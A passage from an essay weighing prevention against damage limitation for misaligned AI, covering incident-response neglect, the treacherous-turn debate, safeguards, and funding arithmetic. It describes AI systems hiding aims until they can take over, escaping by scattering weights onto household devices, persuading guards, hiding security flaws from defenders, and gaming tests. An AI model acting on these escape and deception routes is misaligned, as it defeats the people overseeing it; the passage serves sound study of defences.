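Incident response scored 11.50 for importance and 1.00 for cost-effectiveness, so the denominator was 11.5. An organisation for sharing incidents across industry and government scored 37.89 and 0.08, so its denominator was roughly 470. The experts thought such an organisation mattered more, but incident response playbooks were much easier to produce, had fewer people already working on them, or both.

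A few experts can change a project's importance score a lot, because a rating of 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4. Suppose 12 experts rate a project, and one gives it a 5, three give it a 4 and eight give it a 3. The average is (100 + 30 + 8)/12 = 11.5, the same as for incident response. If three of the experts who gave a 3 had given a 5 instead, the average would be 36.25, which would put the project in the top ten. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that incident response is unimportant. The experts also almost certainly gave their ratings before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have changed a few of them.

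Incident sharing came second, but Gekker and colleagues merged three projects into that entry, and its rank comes from one of them. In that project, governments would give AI companies intelligence about threats to the companies' security, which would mostly help against spies and thieves. The proposed organisation for sharing incidents came seventh when scored separately.

The accompanying analysis supports a narrower version of the complaint. It mentions many existing efforts to improve AI incident response, but finds that misalignment incidents, along with model theft and some kinds of attack, "fall largely outside existing frameworks". The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks have the same gap.

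### The opposite complaint about natural disasters

People who study natural disasters usually complain that governments pay for relief and neglect preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness. This gave politicians an incentive to favor relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

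This overlaps with the complaint about AI, although the two seem to contradict each other. Preparing for a flood can mean building a levee, which resembles prevention, or training rescue crews, which is damage limitation. Playbooks, backup models and shutdown drills are also preparations, although people use them only after something has gone wrong. Like rescue training, they are politically weak because somebody has to pay for them while everything is working.

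In 2026, OpenAI similarly paid for new response procedures, round-the-clock alerts and a faster shutdown system only after the break-in became public, although it could presumably have afforded most of them a year earlier.

The comparison with natural disasters is less useful for the largest AI emergencies. Floods and hurricanes happen often enough that relief agencies have budgets and experienced staff, and voters remember the last one. No country has yet had to recover from a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so even emergency response, which disaster agencies do get money for, has no established budget or agency for AI.

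### Which work companies already pay for

Companies have a strong reason to pay to limit damage when they would suffer most of it themselves. Suppose a team that restores service after outages costs $3 million a year and saves the company $10 million. The company will hire the team on its own. Suppose that keeping track of every model trained on another model's output also costs $3 million a year and prevents $10 million of damage, but $8 million of that damage would have fallen on other people. This work is just as valuable to society, but the company would lose $1 million a year by doing it.

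Sorting the work this way gives a more useful answer than a single judgement about the whole field.

| Kind of work | Who has a reason to pay | How neglected it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring service after outages and removing intruders | The company, which would lose customers | Not neglected |
| Monitoring models for misaligned behaviour | Mainly the company | Less neglected since the 2026 break-ins, though uneven |
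| Retraining one faulty model | The company, with help from academic research | Not neglected, but poorly tested on misalignment that arose by accident |
| Playbooks and drills for misalignment incidents | The company, partly because of new laws | Neglected until recently |
| Finding and recalling every model that learned from a faulty one | Partly the company, partly its users and other developers | Neglected |
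| Practising a national response | The public | Badly neglected |

The broad complaint that damage limitation is neglected is wrong about the first row. When OpenAI withdrew the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it already had the staff, the old version and the computing capacity it needed, all of which it would have wanted for ordinary faults. The same arrangements will probably help companies deal with a misaligned model that annoys customers, whatever researchers choose to study.

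Those arrangements help less when the model does what customers want, or when the harm falls on third parties, as it did in the 2026 break-ins. Incident reporting laws can give a developer more reason to care about such harm, but most are new, and they are clearer about notifying the authorities than about helping the people affected.

Research on contaminated model families has mostly studied how faults spread. Companies have some reason to work on the problem, because they don't want faults in their own future products. But OpenAI's slow search for the last version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack suggests that even listing its own models, a simpler task, had not been a priority. Tracing a model's descendants through other companies' training data would be much harder, and no single company would get most of the benefit.

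The public literature on national emergencies is a fairly small number of reports, many from RAND and most published since 2025. A drill more realistic than RAND's exercises would need network operators, cloud companies and power companies to give up staff time and perhaps interrupt their services. Each would bear its own costs, while most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers, so such a drill is unlikely unless a government pays for it or requires it.

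## Can damage be limited if the failure is sudden, hidden or irreversible?

Playbooks and drills help only if people have time to act after a failure begins. Some researchers expect the worst failures of misaligned systems to leave no time to respond. They think a system capable of defeating its overseers would behave well until the overseers could no longer stop it, so its first serious failure would be irrecoverable, meaning that no human response could restore control or undo the decisive harm. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, calls all other resilience efforts meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

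### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Developers might keep a new AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well there. A friendly system will pass this test, but so will an unfriendly one that understands it must behave well to be released.

Bostrom also imagined how years of real experience could mislead people. Early driverless cars crash, smarter ones crash less, and other machines follow the same pattern, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That holds only until a system is smart enough to gain by pretending to be safe. If such a system expected its developers to give its successor similar aims, it might even malfunction deliberately so that they would trust their repairs.

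In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", when a misaligned system would first be able to kill everyone. Nobody would be left to learn from a failure at that point. Engineers usually solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again, and he accepts that they can learn a good deal this way from weak AI systems. He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

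Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They distinguish the period before a misaligned AI could kill everyone if it tried from the period after. Developers have to do all their testing before, but need the results to hold after. They compare this to making your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or take the job away from him, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

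### What the argument depends on

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that a harmful process becomes a global catastrophe only if it interferes with people's response or has too much momentum for them to stop. A misaligned system might interfere with the response by hiding, or move too fast for people to stop it. The treacherous turn depends on how abruptly AI abilities grow and how much people can learn from earlier failures.

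Yudkowsky expects abilities to rise sharply at some point, and many safety methods to fail at about the same time. He relies partly on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their growing intelligence helped them do so. Then technology advanced rapidly, and people began using contraception. If AI develops in a similar way, developers might go straight from a model that cannot take over to one that can, with no model in between that tries and fails.

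A system that understands its situation can also choose what its overseers see, which makes every other problem harder to study. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligent systems, roughly half of those problems will first appear after the systems have begun to deceive people.

A system could remain hidden even after a response that seemed to work. Gruetzemacher describes one that splits up its weights and stores them on household devices before responders contain it. A small program monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that governments have relaxed their restrictions. The revived copy might run very slowly, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed.

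Speed matters because responders need time even after they notice a problem. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a system emails orders to online laboratories, pays or tricks somebody into mixing what they send back, and builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. The technology is speculative, and the argument doesn't depend on this weapon. But it does require the system to become independent of human infrastructure, because until then people can still shut down the data centres and power stations it relies on.

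The most important assumption is that earlier failures won't teach people what they need to know. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, developers want to know what an AI will do when it has a real chance to go rogue, but they cannot safely give it one to find out. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, though, and thinks experiments on AI behaviour can achieve a great deal, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

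Good behaviour today cannot refute the argument, since anyone who accepts it expects good behaviour until the end. This makes it frustrating to debate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer analogies instead of the evidence their book's title calls for. A review in Lawfare considers their thesis unproven because they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Damage limitation depends mostly on the last of these questions.

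### Will weaker systems fail first?

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people get only one critical try, and he sees a "good chance" that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

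Christiano replies that developers constantly reward models for impressive work, so training should weed out any model that hides its abilities while it waits. People should therefore see a model do something slightly less impressive before any model can design microscopic weapons. He also expects AI to speed up research gradually. By the time it doubles the pace of AI research, it should be greatly speeding up alignment research too.

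This works better against hidden abilities than against hidden aims, because a model can show everything it can do and still hide what it would do if given the opportunity. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He grants that if they fail to solve it, they will not notice the problems it hides, but says that in that case they were going to die anyway. If they solve it, they can study the remaining problems openly.

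Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, replies in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold.

In the discussion under Barak's post, one commenter changes the story of Bob so that many Bobs start as interns, then become managers, and perhaps later mayors and governors. To surprise everyone at the end, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. The commenter thinks people would see larger and larger failures along the way, although they might explain them away.

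The strength of this argument depends on whether people recognise slips. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day and gives itself away in one session in a million, on average. If people recognise every slip, its chance of going undetected for a month is about one in ten trillion (e^−30). If they recognise only one slip in a hundred, because the others look like ordinary mistakes, the chance rises to 74% (e^−0.3). A model that never considers taking over until a real opportunity arises would not slip at all before then.

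Whether people get a warning also depends on whether a misaligned system would wait. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now, and it expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different aims. It gains nothing by waiting, so it might try immediately, and nine times out of ten the attempt would fail and give people a warning they could survive. But if it expects later models to share its aims, as the research on subliminal learning suggests they might, it can leave the attempt to them.

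A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, in which AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence. People would have years of useful experience with failures, but that experience might stop being useful after the jump, when they needed it most.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

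Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep a capable AI system from becoming a powerful one, and they would concentrate on doing so. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume instead that a capable enough system will get power whatever people do, so that everything depends on its aims.

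They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If an owner asks a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it robs a shop, the owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They consider deception harder to deal with, but still "a mere engineering problem". Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on protections outside the model, such as limited permissions and secure infrastructure.

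The robot is a poor test of the treacherous turn, because a deceptive robot would pay for the paperclips. Protections outside the model are a better answer. The AuditBench results suggest that looking inside the model may help less than hoped, at least for now. Organisations also don't always promote AI systems carefully, as the rush to adopt OpenClaw in China showed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a general forecasting contest in which ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals' lead was 20 points in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may still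 be right, but that looks much less likely than when they made it.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements settled the question. The chance of resolving the uncertainty is a good reason to do the research, but it does not reduce the risk in the meantime. A government deciding whether to prepare for an impact before the later measurements would have had to rely on the 2% estimate.

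*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) treats a measure as more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that strict limits on who may have advanced AI would require increasingly extraordinary measures and might gain only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. It instead favors government efforts to help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves, pay people to find security flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

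They point out that software has been finding security flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone can download this software, it became mainly a tool for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

That essay is about people who misuse AI, and only part of it applies to misaligned systems. A secure power grid helps against both. But when a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital can defend itself with another copy of the same model. If the model is misaligned, the hospital's copy may undermine the defense, for example by reporting most of the security flaws it finds but hiding a few.

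Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the earlier essay that the two kinds of danger may call for conflicting policies. Making AI widely available can help a society cope with ordinary harm, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

### Limits that bind even a superior system

In *Option control*, Carlsmith examines why people assume that nobody could deny a superintelligent system the chance to take over. He thinks the strongest version of this view relies on the claim that only another superintelligent agent could stop such a system. If so, people could not defend themselves without first building a superintelligence they could trust.

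*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of their RAND report, offers the more hopeful hypothesis that engineers can base safeguards on the laws of physics and mathematics, which any system has to obey, however clever it is. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

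Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the secret key is 5. Alice adds them, drops the tens, and sends 2. AIvan sees the 2, but each message from 0 to 9 would produce a 2 with exactly one key, and all ten keys were equally likely. So AIvan knows no more about the message than before. In symbols, P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*), where *m* is the message and *c* is what Alice sent. Extra intelligence doesn't help AIvan work out the message from the 2, so it has to steal the key or persuade someone to reveal it.

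Few safeguards are this strong. Most encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the mathematical theory of hard problems sets no practical limit on AI. The theory's results mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, while an attacker needs to solve only the case it faces.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet virus, for instance, reached machines kept off the internet. A hostile system might not even need anyone's secrets, because it could kill 1% of the world's population and threaten the rest. Engineers would struggle to secure every weapon, water supply and self-driving car it might use.

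People are often the weakest part of a safeguard. In a series of conversations, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and often talked the other person into releasing him. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may alert the defenders, so a safeguard should require several people to agree.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and guards report a tenth of its failed attempts. If one guard can open the door, and the system keeps trying at different sites, it has a 71% chance of succeeding before anyone reports it (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). If three guards must agree and each decides independently, its chance at any one site falls to 0.8% and its overall chance to about 7%. That is still too high when success would be catastrophic, but it is a big improvement for two extra guards per site. The improvement will be smaller if the same trick works on all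 three.

Gruetzemacher builds on this by proposing to move emergencies from "impossible" to "extremely costly". He wants to close the routes that would certainly work, so that a hostile system has to rely on routes that might fail and expose it. He expects this to deter some systems from trying. But a system might wait instead, and its good behaviour in the meantime would look like alignment. The delay would help only if people used it to discover the problem, or to improve their defences faster than the system's abilities grew.

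Vermeer doubts that a hostile system could be stopped once it has spread, so the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. They seem most promising for a few vital things, such as nuclear launch controls and the off switches of power stations. Protecting these might remove some of the ways to do irrecoverable harm, though many other ways to do harm would remain.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

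Most of the failures described so far, from GPT-4o's flattery to the Hugging Face break-in, were visible and recoverable. OpenAI's agents revealed a dangerous tendency when all they stood to gain was a better test score. Christiano and Barak would expect weak systems to fail like this.

However, people who fear a treacherous turn would expect much the same failures, because these systems were too weak to take over. Suppose someone gives the two views even odds, and thinks such failures were 95% likely if trouble will grow gradually and 80% likely if a treacherous turn is coming. Seeing the failures should raise their confidence in gradual trouble only from 50% to 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75).

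The early signs of deception are more informative. In 2022 Yudkowsky described AI deceiving its developers as a problem that would appear once AI was superintelligent. Milder forms appeared much sooner, in OpenAI's agents and in AISI's tests. So researchers can study deception while they can still survive it, as Christiano hoped. But by Yudkowsky's reasoning, they should also worry that models will be able to hide many of the problems yet to appear.

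Failures can also be sudden without any system planning them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, cites research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Large numbers of agents interacted there, and they created a new "religion", hired people outside normal channels and produced new malware. According to the institute, no agent's designer intended this and nobody could stop it once it had begun. Monitoring each agent separately could not have detected it, because it arose from their interactions. It did not lead to a catastrophe, but more capable agents might do much more harm in the same way.

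People may also have less time to learn from each failure. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. This is faster growth rather than a sudden jump. But Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its break-ins, and at the new pace its models would improve about as much in three months as they used to in six.

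Christiano expected AI to be greatly speeding up alignment research by the time it doubled the pace of AI research. METR's estimate doesn't show whether that is happening, because it covers well-specified tasks, and alignment researchers often have no agreed way to tell whether they have succeeded. If AI helps them less than it helps the people building more capable models, weaker systems may still fail first, but researchers will understand less about each failure before the next model arrives.

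### Making an irrecoverable failure less terrible

In 2016 Lukas Gloor, then at the Foundational Research Institute, proposed a way to limit damage even if people permanently lose control of AI. His paper, *Suffering-focused AI safety*, points out that if an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity, the amount of suffering that follows could vary enormously. The AI might leave a lifeless planet, or it might create vast numbers of beings that suffer. Gloor wants developers to identify the outcomes they least want and steer AI away from them with what he calls "fail-safe" measures. He argues that avoiding these outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right.

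In 2019 an accident at OpenAI showed the kind of error that such measures might guard against. Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write what people had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. If a much more powerful system had learned in detail what people value, a similar mistake could be far worse than a mistake in a system that knew nothing about human values. One fail-safe might be to design the system's goal so that no single error could turn it into its opposite.

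Nobody knows whether such a measure would last in a system that had acquired its own aims or could rewrite itself. If developers could reliably build in even one lasting prohibition, they would have solved part of the alignment problem. The value of the idea also depends on moral views, because someone who thinks hardly anything could be worse than extinction will see little to gain from it. Gloor replies that people with very different moral views agree that preventing suffering on a vast scale is important.

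### How much of the risk is irrecoverable?

Much of this disagreement is about how much of the total risk comes from irrecoverable failures. To calculate this share, one would multiply the probability of each possible failure by the harm it would do if nobody responded, then divide the total for irrecoverable failures by the total for all failures. If the share is 90%, even a perfect response to every failure could directly remove only the other 10% of the expected harm.

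Suppose 999 out of 1,000 serious failures are recoverable, and the remaining one does 10,000 times as much harm as each of the others. That one failure then accounts for 10,000 ÷ 10,999, or 91%, of the total harm. If it is only 100 times as harmful, it accounts for 9%. So people can agree that almost every failure will be recoverable and still disagree about whether most of the risk comes from recoverable failures.

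Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put the share of risk that comes from irrecoverable failures close to 100%, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put it much lower. Christiano is harder to place, because he takes an abrupt coup seriously but also expects earlier failures to teach people how to prevent one. The share falls if engineers make recovery possible, even if difficult, where it was impossible before, or if a recoverable failure shows developers how to avoid an irrecoverable one.

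Several kinds of evidence could move people's estimates.

| What to look at | Would suggest a higher share | Would suggest a lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to escape control | Capable models behave well until they have a real chance of success | Weaker models make hopeless attempts, and people catch them |
| Alignment audits | Newer models hide planted aims better than auditors can find them | Auditors find nearly all planted aims without any hints |
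| Successive models | Models try to pass their aims on to their successors | Models show no loyalty to their successors |
| Growth in abilities | Large jumps from one model to the next | Steady growth, even when AI does most of the research |
| Tests of safeguards | AI systems regularly get past off switches and groups of guards | Safeguards delay even the strongest systems and expose their attempts |

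A long period without failures would be the hardest evidence to interpret, because it would look the same whether developers had solved alignment or their systems had learned to wait before acting on misaligned aims. Audits could help to tell these apart if colleagues of the auditors hid aims in the newest models for them to find. The lack of failures would be more reassuring if the auditors kept finding these planted aims and no others, but it would mean very little if they began to miss them.

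## How should research effort be divided between prevention and damage limitation?

People who agree on how much of the risk is irrecoverable can still disagree about what to fund, because they also have to judge how much another researcher or another $10 million would achieve in each kind of work, given what others already do. Nobody has measured this for misaligned AI systems, but simple arithmetic borrowed from research on extinction and on insurance shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

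### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe human extinction as the result of a process that gets past prevention, response and resilience in turn. The probability of extinction from a given risk is therefore

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability of a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Most damage limitation aims to reduce *g*, though stored food and similar preparations also reduce *e*.

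Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*, the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare how many times a sum of money could halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points it would take off. If *c* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, taking 0.1 off *c* halves the risk of extinction, while taking 0.1 off *g* reduces it by only a fifth.

A probability close to 1 is often very hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid hitting the Earth would almost certainly cause global damage, and there may be little anyone can do about that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on "futile responses" to an asteroid. They would fund work to find and deflect it beforehand, and to secure food production in case that failed.

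Someone who expects a treacherous turn sees misaligned AI in much the same way, except that stored food would probably help less, because a system trying to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid, could look for survivors and anticipate their plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who use such a system as one of their examples, are slightly more hopeful about responding to it than to an asteroid. They expect it to grow from a small problem to an enormous one in very few steps. That leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step could make a great difference.

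When every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend funding all three, because once people have done the cheap and effective projects in one layer, the next dollar achieves more in another. A funder with little money may run out before reaching that point, so spreading money over all the layers tends to be worthwhile only when the budget is large.

The formula counts only extinction, but a catastrophe that people contain may still kill thousands. Prevention would avoid those deaths too, so anyone who also cares about smaller disasters should put somewhat more effort into it than the formula suggests.

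### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a similar distinction for any costly accident. "Self-protection" makes a loss less likely, as sound wiring does for a house fire, and "self-insurance" makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do. Courbage, Peter and colleagues survey the later research in *Prevention and Precaution* and call both "prevention", so economists' findings about "prevention" may also apply to damage limitation.

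Suppose a company spends *x* on lowering the chance of an incident and *y* on lowering the damage. Its expected total cost is

*p*(*x*)*D*(*y*) + *x* + *y*

where *p*(*x*) now stands for the chance of an incident and *D*(*y*) for the damage it would do. To minimise the total, the company should increase each kind of spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected damage. For prevention this means −*p*′(*x*)*D*(*y*) = 1, and for damage limitation −*p*(*x*)*D*′(*y*) = 1. (The minus signs are there because both *p* and *D* fall as spending rises.)

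An extra dollar spent on prevention saves −*p*′(*x*)*D*(*y*), which is proportional to the damage *D*. If the company gets better at limiting damage, *D* falls and that dollar saves less. Likewise, better prevention lowers *p*, so an extra dollar spent on limiting damage saves less.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost $100 million. Better training of its coding agent would lower the chance to 9%, which saves $1 million a year on average. But if good backups had already reduced the damage to $40 million, the same training would save only $400,000 a year. If the training costs $600,000 a year, it is worth buying only if the company doesn't have those backups.

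This is consistent with the halving rule. The training removes a tenth of the expected loss with or without the backups, but that tenth is worth fewer dollars once the backups are in place because the expected loss is already smaller. Success in one kind of work is therefore a reason for the company to spend less on the whole problem, but it need not change how the company divides the remaining spending.

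If the total budget is fixed, the best split depends on how effective extra spending is in each area. Suppose 1% more spending on prevention always lowers the chance of an incident by 0.3%, and 1% more on damage limitation always lowers the damage from an incident by 0.6%. The company should then spend a third of its budget on prevention and two-thirds on damage limitation, regardless of how large the budget is or how dangerous the system is.

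So far we have assumed that the company cares only about its average loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million has another reason to limit damage. If it pays for prevention and the incident happens anyway, it is worse off than if it had paid for nothing, whereas backups help it most when an incident happens. This is one reason economists struggle to say whether cautious people should spend more on prevention. *The prevention puzzle*, a review of fifty years of research since Ehrlich and Becker, calls the effect of risk aversion "complex". It identifies three reasons people prevent too little, including that they react too weakly to changes in probability.

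### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Let *c* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, so the risk of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A funder could spend one unit of money to cut either *c* by 10% or *g* by 30%. Response might offer the bigger cut because fewer people have worked on it and some of the easy projects remain.

Spending the unit on prevention lowers *c* to 0.18 and the risk from 0.05 to 0.045. Spending it on response lowers *g* to 0.35 and the risk to 0.035, which is three times the reduction. At these rates, halving *c* would take between six and seven units, and halving *g* would take about two.

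These rates would soon change. Suppose a second unit spent on response cuts *g* by only 15% and a third by 7.5%, while each unit spent on prevention still cuts *c* by 10%. A funder with two units should spend both on response, while one with ten should switch to prevention after the second. Only the richer funder pays for both kinds of work, even though the two agree on all the estimates.

### Adding irrecoverable failures

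The example assumes that people have some chance of containing any catastrophe. Now let a share *h* of catastrophes be irrecoverable, so that they become global whatever anyone does. The remaining share, 1 − *h*, become global with probability *g* as before. The middle factor changes from *g* to

*h* + (1 − *h*)*g*

At *h* = 0.5, for instance, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Response can still cut *g* by 30%, but this helps with only half of the catastrophes, so the factor falls to 0.675.

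| Irrecoverable share, *h* | Risk before spending | After one unit on prevention | After one unit on response | Reduction from response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0450 | 0.0350 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.0750 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.0900 | 0.0810 | 0.0870 | about 3% |

Prevention reduces the risk by 10% in every row because it can avert both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes. Response is three times as effective as prevention when all catastrophes are recoverable, equally effective when half are, and a third as effective when only a fifth are.

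People disagree widely about *h*, but a funder doesn't have to settle on one value. Risk rises linearly with *h*, so only the average matters. A funder who thinks 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely can act as if *h* were 0.5, as long as the other numbers would be the same in both cases.

Two assumptions in the table are more doubtful. One is that humanity is as likely to survive an irrecoverable catastrophe as any other global catastrophe. If an AI system that had taken over were certain to kill everyone, *e* would reduce only the risk from recoverable catastrophes. Response would then match prevention when a third of catastrophes were irrecoverable, rather than half.

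The other is that prevention works equally well against both kinds of failure. A test before release might catch clumsy systems but miss one that is hiding its aims. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and prevention still cuts *c* by 10%, but only by avoiding recoverable catastrophes. The risk then falls from 0.075 to 0.07, or by about 7%, and response is the better choice again. So concern about a treacherous turn is a good reason to favour prevention only if that prevention would work on a deceptive system, and more of the usual tests would not be enough.

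### Layers that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities makes several weak defences look very strong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If every technique fails in exactly the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

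Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula allows for this, because *g* is the chance that response fails after prevention has failed. But researchers could easily estimate *g* from the wrong incidents. Suppose a company's responders contain half the faults they practise on. A model that has deceived the company's auditors may well deceive the monitors too, and the responders might contain only one such case in ten. If *c* is 0.2, the chance of an uncontained catastrophe is then 0.18, rather than the 0.1 estimated from practice.

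Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as other techniques. For example, if a developer's alignment training fails 20% of the time, adding a second training method that fails 10% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. Adding an off switch that fails 40% of the time, for unrelated reasons, leaves an 8% chance that both the training and the switch fail.

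Damage limitation is more useful when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as prevention. A backup the agent can't reach or a power switch that works by hand should help regardless of what deceived the auditors, but a monitor built from the same model as the agent may not. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively find that many of their weaknesses overlap. They leave monitoring and similar safeguards out of the comparison, but call them promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

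### Does a safety net make developers reckless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. A company that trusts its shutdown system might release a model it would otherwise have tested for another month.

A small increase in developers' carelessness would be enough to cancel the benefit of response work, because carelessness causes more catastrophes of both kinds, recoverable and irrecoverable, and response work helps only with the recoverable ones. In the worked example with *h* at 0.5, one unit spent on response reduces the risk by 10%. If developers then become careless and *c* rises by about 11%, from 0.2 to 0.222, the risk returns to its original level. With no irrecoverable failures, *c* would have to rise by 43% to cancel the gain. At *h* = 0.8, a rise of just over 3% is enough.

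The best-known evidence of such behaviour comes from road safety. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, which linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving that partly offset the protection. Later researchers found rougher play in youth ice hockey where helmets were compulsory.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a review by Hedlund, who found the effect in some settings and not in others. According to Hedlund, it depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to take more risk, and how much control they have. All four conditions seem to hold for the head of an AI company, who knows about the emergency plan, may well believe in it, would profit from an earlier release and can order one. But nearly all of this research is about people's own health and injuries,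 and a company might behave differently.

Competition could make the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at little cost. Companies can use the breakthrough to run the same systems more safely, or to run more powerful systems at the old level of risk and beat their rivals. In some cases competition cancels the whole safety benefit. But a company that cannot go any faster keeps the full gain in safety.

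The worry about moral hazard applies to prevention as well, because the breakthrough in that story is in alignment. A developer that trusts its alignment training might take as many risks as one that trusts its off switch. Moral hazard is therefore a weak reason to move money from damage limitation to prevention, unless someone can show that damage limitation encourages much more recklessness than prevention does.

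*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides some theoretical support for the worry. It models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, each holds back out of self-interest. In between, either racing or restraint can persist. In one example, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the paper's danger scale. Damage limitation that reduced the danger from 0.9 to 0.4 would therefore lead both companies to race, when restraint had been possible before.

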